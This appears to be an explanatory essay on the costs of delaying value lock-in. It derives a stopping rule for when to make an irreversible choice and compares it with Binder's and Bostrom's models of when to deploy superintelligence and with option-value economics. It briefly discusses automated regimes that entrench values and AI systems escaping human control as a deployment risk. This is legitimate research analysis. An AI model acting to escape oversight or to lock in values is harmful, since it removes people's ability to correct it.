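# The costs of delaying value lock-in under time-sensitive moral views

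## What value lock-in is, and which moral views count waiting as a loss

Value lock-in is an event after which people can hardly change the values that shape the long-term future. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, popularized the idea in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot but may at some point set into a lasting shape, beautiful or deformed. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, identifies three claims behind this comparison and calls them all contentious: society is fairly plastic at present, people can shape the values of the future, and history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity.

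If a choice is that hard to undo, it seems wise to delay it until people have thought it through. Several philosophers have proposed such a delay, and some would have it last thousands of years. On some moral views, though, waiting does harm, because people die, suffering continues or resources run down in the meantime.

Writers differ a little on how strictly to define value lock-in, which can happen to good values as well as bad ones. *Value lock-in*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, describes a state in which the values that determine the future of Earth-originating life "can no longer be altered". The economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a discussion of MacAskill's book in Overcoming Bias, describes a point when the values that control actions stop changing. "Can hardly change" is the more useful wording, since values that people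 could change only through ruinous sacrifice raise nearly the same worry as values that nobody could change.

### Lock-in by decision and lock-in by drift

Suppose one country or coalition grows much stronger than the rest of the world combined and in effect governs the world. Its leaders write their values into a constitution and hand the army and civil service to automated systems that obey it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the possible consequences of very fast AI progress, explains why such a regime might last. Rulers have always needed supporters, whose loyalty wavers, but rulers with loyal machines could manage with far fewer. Scriptures and constitutions have helped religions and states survive for centuries, partly because people can copy a text unchanged, and an AI system's values might persist in the same way. Leaders might also be able to shape the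 preferences of later generations. Without competition from rival states, little would force the regime to change.

Lock-in can also build up without anyone choosing it. Suppose millions of people put their moral questions to the same few chatbots, and developers train the next chatbots partly on what those people write. Each round narrows the range of opinion slightly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models this loop mathematically, with the feedback itself and people's excessive trust in the chatbots as the main drivers. In the accompanying simulations, the variety of views fell well before the population reached its final, locked state. The paper also analyzes WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and finds losses of conceptual diversity that coincided with the release of new model versions. It calls this partial support for its hypothesis. However,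 the paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a population becomes entrenched in confident false beliefs, which is narrower than value lock-in as defined above, and a drop in variety in chat logs does not show that values have become permanently fixed.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the general idea of lock-in to the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that chance events early on can fix the path of a whole system, and to Douglass North, who argued that high transaction costs keep inefficient institutions in place. In the paper's own model, a population creates the norms it lives by, and values that become fixed among a few very well-connected members spread disproportionately to everyone else. This kind of drift is harder to postpone than a decision because there is never a point at which anyone could choose to wait.

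### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for postponing lock-in is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. The last of these is itself a lock-in of bad values. *What is existential security*, a forum post made up largely of passages from the book, sets out the three phases of his strategy for humanity: reach existential security, hold the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential.

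Existential security is a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Ord calculates that if humanity cut the risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century (1 percent, then 0.9, then 0.81), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90 percent. At a steady 1 percent per century, a civilisation that spent 10,000 years reflecting would have only about a 37 percent chance of reaching the end of that period.

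The long reflection is the period of low risk that follows, in which humanity works out what is of value before it takes irreversible steps. The blog Formulalessness, in *Reading List Preview* (2022), quotes Ord as saying that its aim is a final answer to which future would be best. He allows that this answer may not be a moral truth, but only the view people would converge on after an ideal process of reflection. If even that proves impossible, the aim becomes the best available conciliation between the remaining views. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he compares the order of the phases to dealing with a fire. People would put it out first, then fit alarms and sprinklers, and only then decide how best to use the building's resources. He says later generations can take up the question of an ideal world, but only the present one can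 secure the future.

Advocates of the long reflection differ by several orders of magnitude on how long it should last. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects most of the figures. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical essay by Felix Stocker, quotes the interview in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

| Proposer | Year | Proposed length |
|---|---|---|
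| Toby Ord | 2020 | "centuries (or more)" |
| William MacAskill | January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| Hilary Greaves and colleagues, research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute | 2019 | "perhaps tens of thousands of years" |
| Wei Dai | 2019 | "thousands or millions of years" |
| William MacAskill | September 2018 | perhaps a million years |

None of these is a calculation. Ord offers his as a guess, and the essay *For A Deep Reflection* reports that he never meant the long reflection as a very exact proposal. MacAskill reasons that if humanity and its descendants may exist for billions of years, 10,000 years of thought is very little by comparison. He has since widened the idea. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the word "viatopia" for any state of the world from which society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be, and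 treats the long reflection as one possible version.

### What a year of waiting costs

MacAskill's proportional argument is more persuasive on an impersonal view, which counts all possible future lives regardless of who lives them, than on a time-sensitive view, on which the same good outcome is worth less if it comes later. Time-sensitive views fall into roughly three families, according to what they count as lost over time.

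On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, which here means mainly the people now alive. If the good outcome is delayed by a year, those who die in that year miss all of it, and the survivors lose a year's enjoyment. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's starting figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Only the deaths that an earlier choice would have prevented count as losses from delay. Every period of reflection in the table is at least as long as a very long human life, so without a great extension of lifespans, nobody now alive would see the reflection end. The loss is also limited, because once everyone now alive has died, there is nobody left whom further waiting could wrong.

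A suffering-focused view gives priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives bads such as suffering four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness, which he does not regard as vastly more. Stricter views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering. On a suffering-focused view, the loss from a year of waiting is the pain, illness and deprivation that an earlier choice would have ended. New people and animals are always being born into these conditions, so the loss can continue for as long as the wait does. It can also grow. Robert Wiblin, interviewing Ord for 80,000 Hours, remarks that factory farms hold more suffering animals every year. But a priority on suffering also gives reason to fear haste, because a badly chosen lock-in could make suffering permanent on a far larger scale. Stocker's example of what a reflection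 should prevent is a slave-owning oligarchy spread across the galaxy.

Other people, who usually hold an impersonal view, object to delay because it wastes resources, not because it makes good things happen later. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Philosophers call this loss astronomical waste. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, the interviewer asks whether this loss should shorten the reflection. MacAskill answers that even a million years is very little time. By his rough figures, Earth will last another 500 million to one billion years, the last stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years, and there are ten trillion galaxies. By his numbers, a million years is one part in a hundred million of the time before the stars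 burn out, and a single year is a million times less. Time is only a proxy, though, since what matters is how much matter and energy is lost in that year. A loss that is negligible as a share of all resources may still be enormous when counted in the lives those resources could have supported.

In each of these families, something is lost while people wait. Pure time preference instead gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later, even if nobody dies, no resources are lost and the benefit is certain to arrive. With a yearly rate *r*, a benefit that arrives after *t* years has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 1 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 37 percent of the same benefit today. Even at 0.1 percent a year, a benefit 10,000 years away counts for about a twenty-thousandth. Anyone can add such a preference to any of the views above, and for small rates it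 adds to the yearly loss. Someone who already counts 1 percent of the attainable value as lost each year, and who adopts a preference of 1 percent, would then count about 2 percent as lost. On a suffering-focused view, it also reduces the weight of far-off suffering relative to present suffering, including suffering that a bad lock-in would cause.

People have long disagreed about whether anyone ought to have a pure time preference. Ord rejects it on ethical grounds. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books agrees, but warns that if we weigh the whole future undiscounted, we risk becoming "moral slaves" to it. Ord does accept discounting for the chance that there will be no future. In the 80,000 Hours interview he considers extinction risks of 50 percent, 2 percent, and one in a million per century. Someone unsure which is right should find that most of the expected value lies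 in the last case, where humanity survives for a million centuries on average. Discounting for extinction risk therefore need not make the far future negligible, whereas a constant pure time preference eventually does.

### Delaying the choice and delaying the technology

The costs listed so far depend on what people put off. A society could in principle cure ageing, and so save the living, while leaving the values of the far future open. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to build AI systems far more capable than people, similarly separates delay in reaching a capability from delay in deploying it. He takes a person-affecting stance and includes temporal discounting among his models. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces his conclusion that, for many settings of the model, it is best to move quickly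 to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His question differs somewhat from the question of when to lock in values, since a society could deploy such systems without fixing its values for good, or drift into lock-in before deploying them. He also leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, which he notes in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* might never get done.

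MacAskill also puts much of the technology before the long reflection. He imagines a society with far greater technological power than ours, which has dealt with poverty and other especially bad problems of the present "along the way". If that sequence is possible, the people alive today, including those who are suffering, give up little during the reflection. Stocker doubts that it is. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and people who live through the wait might have to go without new technologies, since longer lives and enhanced minds are among the things the reflection is supposed to judge. Hanson (2021) goes further in his post *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

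The two delays are hardest to separate in the case of resources. The Global Priorities Institute's example of an irreversible decision that might warrant a long reflection is whether to attempt to spread to the stars. If settlement is the irreversible step, delaying that step also delays using the stars' energy, unless people could gather resources without deciding what to use them for. The link seems weaker for medicine, though a treatment that changed human nature would strengthen it.

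How long should humanity delay an irreversible choice about its values? Each year of delay may improve the choice, but the loss from waiting depends on what one considers good and on how much of that good can arrive before the choice.

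## A rule for how long to wait

Suppose a society has to make one irreversible choice about its values and can pick the year in which to make it. If it chose today, the chance of a badly wrong choice would be *p*₀. People then reflect, argue and do research, and the chance falls. The simplest assumption is that they remove the same proportion of the remaining error every year, so that a chance of 50 percent becomes 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. After *t* years the chance of error is

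*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ · e^(−*rt*)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and *r* is now the learning rate, not a rate of time preference. The formula assumes that error falls continuously, so a fall of 10 percent a year gives an *r* of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and a fall of 1 percent a year gives about 0.01005. Whether reflection reduces error in this way is contested.

Meanwhile value drains away at the waiting cost rate *c*, which leaves a share e^(−*ct*) of it after *t* years. At 2.5 percent a year, about 78 percent remains after a decade. If a good choice secures whatever remains and a bad choice is worth nothing, the expected value of choosing after *t* years is

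*V*(*t*) = e^(−*ct*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. The best moment to choose is when their product peaks.

### Deriving the rule

Take a moment when the remaining chance of error is *p*, and consider waiting one more year. Learning removes about *r·p* from the chance of error. The delay costs a share *c* of the value, but only in the cases where the choice would have gone right, since a botched choice had no value to lose. The expected loss is therefore *c*·(1 − *p*). Waiting pays as long as *r·p* is larger than *c*·(1 − *p*), and the two are equal when

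*p** = *c*/(*c* + *r*)

So one should commit once the remaining chance of error, *p*, falls to *p** = *c*/(*c* + *r*). Calculus gives the same answer. The slope of *V* is e^(−*ct*)·[*r·p* − *c*(1 − *p*)], which is positive while *p* is above *p** and negative once it is below. Since *p* only falls, *V* has a single peak, at *p* = *p**.

With an error of 50 percent, learning at 10 percent a year and a waiting cost of 2.5 percent, another year removes about five percentage points of error and costs 1.25 points of expected value. By the time the error is down to 19 percent, the gain and the loss are both about two points, and every later year loses more than it gains. The time it takes to get there is

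*t** = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*c* + *r*)/*c*]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the chance of error is already low enough that the best wait is zero. If the initial chance of error is 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile only when *r* is greater than *c*, meaning that error shrinks faster than value does. If the initial chance is 10 percent, *r* must be more than nine times *c*.

The rule treats a bad choice as worth nothing, but a bad lock-in could be much worse. If it is as bad as a good one is good, and delay shrinks both in the same proportion, the threshold halves. At a learning rate of 10 percent, that adds about 6.6 years to any wait that was already worthwhile. If the bad outcome is ten times as bad as the good one is good, the threshold falls to an eleventh and the added wait is about 23 years. The added wait grows only logarithmically as the bad outcome gets worse.

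### Binder's model and Bostrom's formula

Binder published a model of this kind in 2021, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He asks when humanity should deploy a superintelligent AI system. Until it does, it faces a constant risk of extinction from other causes. Deployment leads either to humanity achieving its potential or to its extinction. The only aim is to maximize the chance that humanity achieves its potential. Bostrom summarizes the model as a tradeoff between the risk that accumulates during the wait and the one-off risk of the transition.

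In Binder's model, the best time to deploy is when the proportional growth in the chance of success equals the background risk of extinction. If the error *p* falls exponentially at rate *r*, the chance of success is 1 − *p* and grows proportionally at *r·p*/(1 − *p*). Setting that equal to *c*, now the yearly risk of extinction, gives the stopping rule again. If that risk is 0.1 percent and the danger of deployment falls 10 percent a year, humanity should deploy when the danger reaches about 1 percent. The model also implies that if the background risk never fades away, humanity should eventually deploy however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever also ends in extinction.

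Bostrom counts something else. In Appendix A of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he works out the expected remaining years of life of an average person now alive if the launch comes at time *t*:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) · 1/*m*₁

The symbol *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40 to match an average of 40 remaining years. After a successful launch the rate falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old held constant for life. As before, *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today and *r* is the learning rate. The first term is the ordinary life a person can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Its maximum is at

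*t** = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The threshold inside this formula is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Replacing *m*₀ with *c* and dropping *m*₁ gives *c*/(*c* + *r*). The *m*₁ term accounts for the value of the ordinary life people live while they wait, with each year worth one fourteen-hundredth of the prize. The correction is small. With even odds at the start and learning at 10 percent a year, the plain rule gives a wait of 9.1 years and Bostrom's formula gives 9.4.

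The match becomes exact in his Appendix C, which lets life after the launch be better as well as longer and adds a pure time preference, ρ. As life after the launch gets better, the threshold approaches (*m*₀ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*), which is the stopping rule with *c* equal to the death rate plus the time preference. In that limit, a time preference of 3 percent raises the acceptable error from 19 to 34 percent and cuts the wait from about 9 years to 3.6. When the prize is only more years of ordinary quality, the same time preference lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because it discounts the distant centuries more than the years people would enjoy anyway. The plain rule therefore best suits views on which the good outcome is worth far more than whatever people have in the meantime.

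Gan (2026) uses the same condition, which he attributes to Binder and Bostrom, to weigh the value of an extra month of pause. His paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, presents an economic model of how fast AI companies should advance.

### How long the waits are

The table starts from a 50 percent chance of error. Its first row uses Bostrom's formula and the other two use the plain rule.

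| What a year of waiting costs | Best wait if error falls 10% a year | Error when choosing | Best wait if error falls 1% a year | Error when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mortality (*m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400) | 9.4 years | 19% | none | 50% |
| A 0.1% risk of catastrophe | 38 years | 0.9% | 170 years | 9% |
| One part in a billion of all value | 170 years | about 1 in 100 million | about 1,500 years | about 1 in 10 million |

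The two waits in the first row match those in the forum version of Bostrom's paper. All the other figures are original arithmetic from the formulas, and the costs in the lower two rows are illustrations, not estimates. One part in a billion stands in for views on which a year's delay wastes only a sliver of the universe's resources. (Bostrom's own table has a slip. For an error of 95 percent that falls 1 percent a year it repeats the 14.3 years that belong to an error of 80 percent. His formula gives 31.4.)

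The recommended wait varies much less across moral views than the cost of waiting does. Between the first row and the last, the yearly cost falls by a factor of 25 million, but at the faster learning rate the wait grows only eighteenfold. Each tenfold cut in the cost adds about 22 years when error falls 10 percent a year and about 230 years when it falls 1 percent. The learning rate matters at least as much as the cost. Someone who accepts a yearly cost of one part in a billion and wants to reflect for 10,000 years would have to assume that learning is very slow, with error falling about 0.13 percent a year and so halving roughly every five centuries.

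### Why fast and slow learning both shorten the wait

As learning slows, the justified wait first lengthens and then shortens. Slower learners need more time to reach any given level of error, but they should also settle for a higher level, and when learning is slow enough, the second effect outweighs the first. In Bostrom's formula, again starting from even odds, the justified wait is only 1.7 years if error falls 90 percent a year, because the danger is nearly gone by then. It is 3.9 years at 50 percent and longest, at about 9.6 years, when error falls between 7 and 8 percent a year. It then shortens to 8.8 years at 5 percent and 1.4 years at 2.5 percent. Below about 2.3 percent there is no reason to wait, since more people would die in the meantime than the learning could be expected to save.

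From even odds, the plain rule never gives a wait longer than about 0.23/*c* years, which it reaches when the learning rate is a little over three times the waiting cost. For ordinary mortality, this maximum is a little over nine years. So no learning rate would justify waiting centuries on behalf of people now alive, if their odds are even and the waiting cost is their deaths.

The ceiling is informative for other views too. At the steady existential risk of 1 percent per century that Ord considers, the longest wait is about 2,300 years when starting from even odds of error. A higher starting error raises the limit, but the wait always stays below 1/*c*, which is about 10,000 years at Ord's rate. The lower end of MacAskill's proposed range is therefore at the very limit of what this risk would allow. A wait that long would be easier to justify if the risk kept falling, as Ord hopes, or if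 a bad lock-in were much worse than nothing.

### Learning that speeds up or stalls

Error probably won't fall by the same proportion every year. Bostrom expects safety to improve very rapidly in the first few weeks or months after a superintelligent system becomes available, when researchers can finally study the real system. Progress then stays fast for about a year, slows for several more, and almost stops after that. When learning slows like this, the stopping rule still works if one uses the current learning rate each year, and following it will usually mean waiting until soon after the fast stage ends.

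The rule can fail when learning speeds up. Suppose nobody learns anything for five years, and then a breakthrough in the sixth year halves an error of 50 percent. With a waiting cost of 2.5 percent a year, someone who applies the rule year by year commits at once, because the first year brings a loss and no gain. Committing at once has an expected value of 50 percent of what is attainable, whereas waiting six years would have raised it to about 65 percent, even after the losses. The condition *r·p* = *c*(1 − *p*) identifies a local peak, and there may be a higher one later. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the capability and then pause depends on a breakthrough of this sort, since he expects research on the finished system to be far more productive than research beforehand.

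The learning rate is also unknown. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the numbers in use are judgments. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a related paper, assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a 47 percent reduction. With error falling that fast every year, the best wait would be under five years if the harm from waiting is ordinary mortality, and about ten if it is a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe. But the paper treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range, and progress in the first year is poor evidence about progress in the tenth. The estimate is also about how fast alignment research reduces the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which is weak evidence of how fast people would learn which values are right.

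Someone who thinks the learning rate is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent could average the two outcomes. With a waiting cost of 2.5 percent, the best fixed wait is then a little over six years. Gan prefers a stricter standard for regulators, who must promise a limit on danger that holds at every speed of learning they cannot rule out. In his example, safety research has to cut the danger of the final AI model by a factor of 57 within 30 months. At his central estimate, this takes at least 17 months even with all computing power devoted to it, so regulators could not keep the promise if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he estimates.

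### Error that never reaches zero

Under the exponential formula, the chance of error approaches zero as the wait gets longer. This seems too optimistic for questions of value. People may share a blind spot that no amount of discussion exposes, or there may be no agreed method for settling the question.

Suppose a tenth of all attempts would go wrong however long people reflected. The error then falls towards 10 percent instead of zero, and the same derivation gives a threshold of (*c* + *r·f*)/(*c* + *r*), where *f* is the floor on the error, here 10 percent. If the error starts at 50 percent and learning closes 10 percent of the remaining gap each year, the floor shortens every wait under the plain rule by only 1.1 years. If learning closes 1 percent of the gap each year, the floor shortens the waits by about 12 years, unless they were already zero.

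So a floor barely changes when people should choose, but it greatly affects how good the choice will be. If each year of waiting loses one part in a billion of the future's value, people should still reflect for about 170 years, but they would then face a 10 percent chance of ruining the future, instead of one in a hundred million without the floor. They therefore have reason to look for ways to lower the floor, or for a choice they could partly undo. If *most* of the error is irreducible, there is no point in waiting long.

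### A date or a policy

A society that commits today to a launch date nine years away will ignore everything it discovers in between. Bostrom therefore separates two things that the learning rate combines: work that makes a system safer, and tests that reveal how safe it is. In his model with tests, the true danger at the outset is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Researchers run a test every time safety work has cut the danger by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current danger. Bostrom then computes when to launch given the results so far.

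Just before the first test, the average danger is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. If error were falling 5 percent a year, his threshold for ordinary mortality would be 32 percent, so people should launch after a pass and keep working after a failure, even though the same amount of time has passed in both cases. Across his scenarios, testing brings some launches forward and delays others, and it always raises the expected value of the outcome. The gains are small, partly because he assumes only a few crude tests, and they disappear if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

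Values would be much harder to test than a machine, because nobody can try out a constitution for the galaxy on a small scale and quickly check whether it was a mistake. The threshold still applies when people choose a policy instead of a date, as long as they use their latest estimate of the error and allow for what they may still learn. It also doesn't by itself lead to endless postponement. A later generation that repeats the calculation with the same *c* and *r* and the error at that time will arrive at the same year. It will postpone again only if its costs or prospects have changed, or if its members lose their nerve. Bostrom compares people who lose their nerve to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps deciding on "not today".

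Some irreversible choices happen in steps, so they have no single date. Gan distinguishes the danger of each month with a powerful AI system from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Slowing the advances adds months of the first danger and leaves the number of steps unchanged, so it helps only if people use the time to make the remaining steps safer. The same distinction applies to lock-in through a series of treaties, settlements or constitutional changes, but the stopping rule doesn't help against lock-in by drift.

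### Who controls the timing

The rule assumes a single decision maker who bears all the costs and can hold everyone else back, but no such person exists. Bostrom concedes that nobody has full control over the timing and warns that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Actors lose different amounts by waiting, and the one that loses most acts first. Binder drew from this the awkward conclusion that better safety methods can increase the total risk. For example, humanity as a whole might face a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, while a government threatened by war faces a 1 percent yearly risk of its own destruction. If error falls 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until it is about 1 percent, but the government will act at about 9 percent. If someone then publishes a safety technique that cuts the error from 20 to 5 percent, the government will go ahead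 immediately, at five times the error humanity should accept.

Rivals also increase the loss from waiting. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone else will lock in bad values first, and one regards that as a total loss, then the annual loss from waiting rises from 2.5 to 12.5 percent. The threshold rises from 19 to 54 percent, and a society that should have waited nine years should now act at once on even odds. This result depends heavily on how bad the rival's choice would be. If the rival would choose just as well, most of the added loss disappears. Tan's *The Suicide Region* similarly models the competition between the United States and China over AI as a game in which each side tries to move first. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that both would delay, yet both are accelerating.

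A lead over rivals can give the leader some time to wait. Gan assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, based on estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If learning reduces error by 10 percent a year, a year of waiting lowers an error of 50 percent to 45 percent, still far above the 19 percent at which the leader should choose. Bostrom's best wait fits within such a lead only when error falls by about 99 percent a year.

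Even a society that fully controlled the timing would have to decide who may choose for it. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom calculates what is good for people without asking what they want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom's formula has no term for consent, but one could require it before the choice is made, however low the error has fallen. The best date would then be the year the error reaches the threshold or the year the majority agrees, whichever comes later.

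## What waiting buys: better judgment and open options

In the 1970s, economists worked out what people gain by postponing a choice they cannot undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied a society's choice between developing land now and leaving it alone until people know how much they value it in its natural state.

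Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth $10 million if a company built it today and $9 million if it waited ten years. The wild valley will turn out to be worth either $4 million or $14 million, with equal odds, and in ten years everyone will know which. It is worth $9 million on average, so building today looks better if the company compares only averages. But a company that waits can build the dam if the valley is worth $4 million and leave it wild if it is worth $14 million, for an average of $11.5 million. That is $2.5 million more than the average from promising today never to build. This difference is the option value of leaving the valley undeveloped.

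Acting now can be better than waiting even when the option value is positive. If ten years of delay cut the dam's value to $5 million, waiting would be worth $9.5 million on average, and the company should build today.

Option value depends on uncertainty, on information that will arrive in time to be useful, and on a choice that people can't reverse. If everyone knew that the valley was worth $9 million, or if nobody would learn anything in the next ten years, the company should build now. It should also build now if it could later remove the dam and restore the valley for nothing. The case for waiting doesn't require the company to dislike risk, since the figures above are plain averages. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, make the same point in general form. They compare a planner who expects to learn more with one who revises his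 plans whenever news arrives but always assumes that no more will come. The second planner undervalues the wild valley and leans towards building too soon.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, and choices of degree if benefits rise in a straight line. Lock-in might be partial, for example if a society fixed some of its values in a treaty and left the rest open, and the benefits need not follow a straight line. Economists disagree about how far the result extends to such cases. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming fails the conditions economists usually use to derive the result. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails them may still show the irreversibility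 effect. By their definition, the effect holds when people who expect to learn more choose something at least as close to the most flexible option as people who expect to learn less. They discuss two genuine exceptions, which they consider special and probably unimportant in practice.

### A choice that is right half the time

Now suppose the choice is between two sets of values, one right and one wrong, and nobody can yet tell which is which. Committing today is right half the time, so it secures half of the attainable value on average. Waiting makes the choice right with probability *q* but costs a share *d* of the value. Waiting is better when *q*(1 − *d*) is more than 1/2, which means

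*d* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

People should accept losing up to half of the total value if waiting would settle the question for certain, but only up to 17 percent if it would raise the odds of a correct answer to 60 percent. The table converts these shares into years, using two of the rates of loss from waiting given in the previous section.

| Chance of being right after the wait | Largest loss worth accepting | Longest wait at 2.5% a year | Longest wait at 0.1% a year |
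|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 28 years | 690 years |
| 90% | 44% | 24 years | 590 years |
| 80% | 38% | 19 years | 470 years |
| 60% | 17% | 7 years | 180 years |
| 51% | 2% | 10 months | 20 years |

These are break-even waits, whereas the stopping rule finds the best wait. Break-even waits are shorter when people's first guess is likely to be right. If people already have a 90 percent chance of being right, even certainty would add at most a tenth of the full value, which justifies a wait of no more than about four years at 2.5 percent a year. As with the stopping rule, a longer wait is justified if a wrong choice would be worse than nothing.

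The formula is most sensitive to how much waiting improves judgment, which is also what people know least about. Few would claim to know whether a century of moral argument would raise the odds from 50 percent to 60 or to 90. At the lower waiting cost, a century's wait is well worth it in either case, but at the higher cost it loses value even if it raises the odds to 100 percent.

### Delay is irreversible too

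In the valley, a company that waits loses some money but can still build the dam, whereas other delays cause harm that can't be undone. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a lake polluted with nutrients, which feed algae. Even after the pollution stops, the algae sink to the bottom and the nutrients recycle, and another species may have permanently replaced the trout. An authority that cleans up the lake can let the pollution resume if it later learns that the lake was never in danger, but one that waits until the lake passes the point of no return can't bring the trout back. Fisher and Hanemann call this kind of irreversibility a "sin of omission". They generalize option value as the value of future information if one acts now, minus its value if one does not. Either acting or waiting may leave people better able to use what they learn.

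Climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. A power company that fits scrubbers to its chimneys can't recover the money if global warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to act now. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls these sunk costs and sunk benefits and says they "work in opposite directions". Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension between emitting too little and investing too little.

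In Pindyck's models, the reason to wait outweighs the reason to act early. One model calculates how costly pollution must become before society should pay to stop it. Uncertainty multiplies the threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows, so the threshold doubles when γ is 2. In another example, the pollutant never decays. Society should act at once if the pollutant's quantity doesn't vary at random, but if it does, society should wait until there are 6.7 million tons, or 16.2 million tons if the variation is four times as large. Pindyck explains that a policy commits society to lower emissions forever, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

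Other economists reach different answers. Saphores and Carr find no simple effect when uncertainty is small, but conclude that society should curb emissions immediately when it is large enough. *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, by Sims, reports that studies often find the economic irreversibility to be larger than the environmental one, and re-examines that finding for a case with an avoidable tipping point. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) concludes that irreversible warming makes early action more valuable as long as there is some chance of reaching the limit, while irreversible investment makes it less valuable. So economics offers no general presumption in favor of waiting, because the answer depends on how much of each choice people could reverse.

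Pindyck's explanation seems to suit value lock-in better than climate policy. He assumes that the whole cost of a policy is sunk and admits this may be extreme, but a lock-in is by definition almost entirely irreversible. A lock-in also commits the whole future, while a year's delay gives up only a year's share of it.

People who die during a delay lose their whole chance at a good outcome. Among 100 people facing the death rate of one in 40 a year that Bostrom assumes, 50 on average will enjoy a good outcome if society commits now with even odds of being right. If society waits 20 years and then has a 90 percent chance of being right, about 39 will have died and about 55 on average will benefit. Waiting benefits more people on average, but the 39 lose the even chance they had and gain nothing from what society learns. Waiting therefore preserves society's option to choose better later, but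 removes the option of a good outcome for anyone who dies first.

Stocker raises the same problem for those who survive. A long reflection might be best for all the people who will ever live, taken together, but he thinks it must be worse than the alternatives for many who live through it. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whom people are working for if progress is the goal. Option value doesn't resolve this problem, because it adds up gains regardless of who receives them.

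### What moral information is worth

In the valley and the lake, people were waiting for facts about the world. People choosing values are also uncertain about what makes an outcome good, and new facts may not settle that. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that the same method applies to this uncertainty. They define moral information as anything that ought to change a person's confidence in at least one fundamental moral claim, whether it is an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is the expected worth of the decision made with it minus that of the decision made without it.

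In their simplest example, an ice-cream seller can rent a beach stall for $10. He will make $50 before rent if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, which are equally likely. Without a forecast, he should rent the stall. A perfect forecast would save him the rent half the time, so it is worth $5 to him. A forecast that is right 90 percent of the time is worth $2.50. A forecast is worth nothing to him if he would rent the stall regardless.

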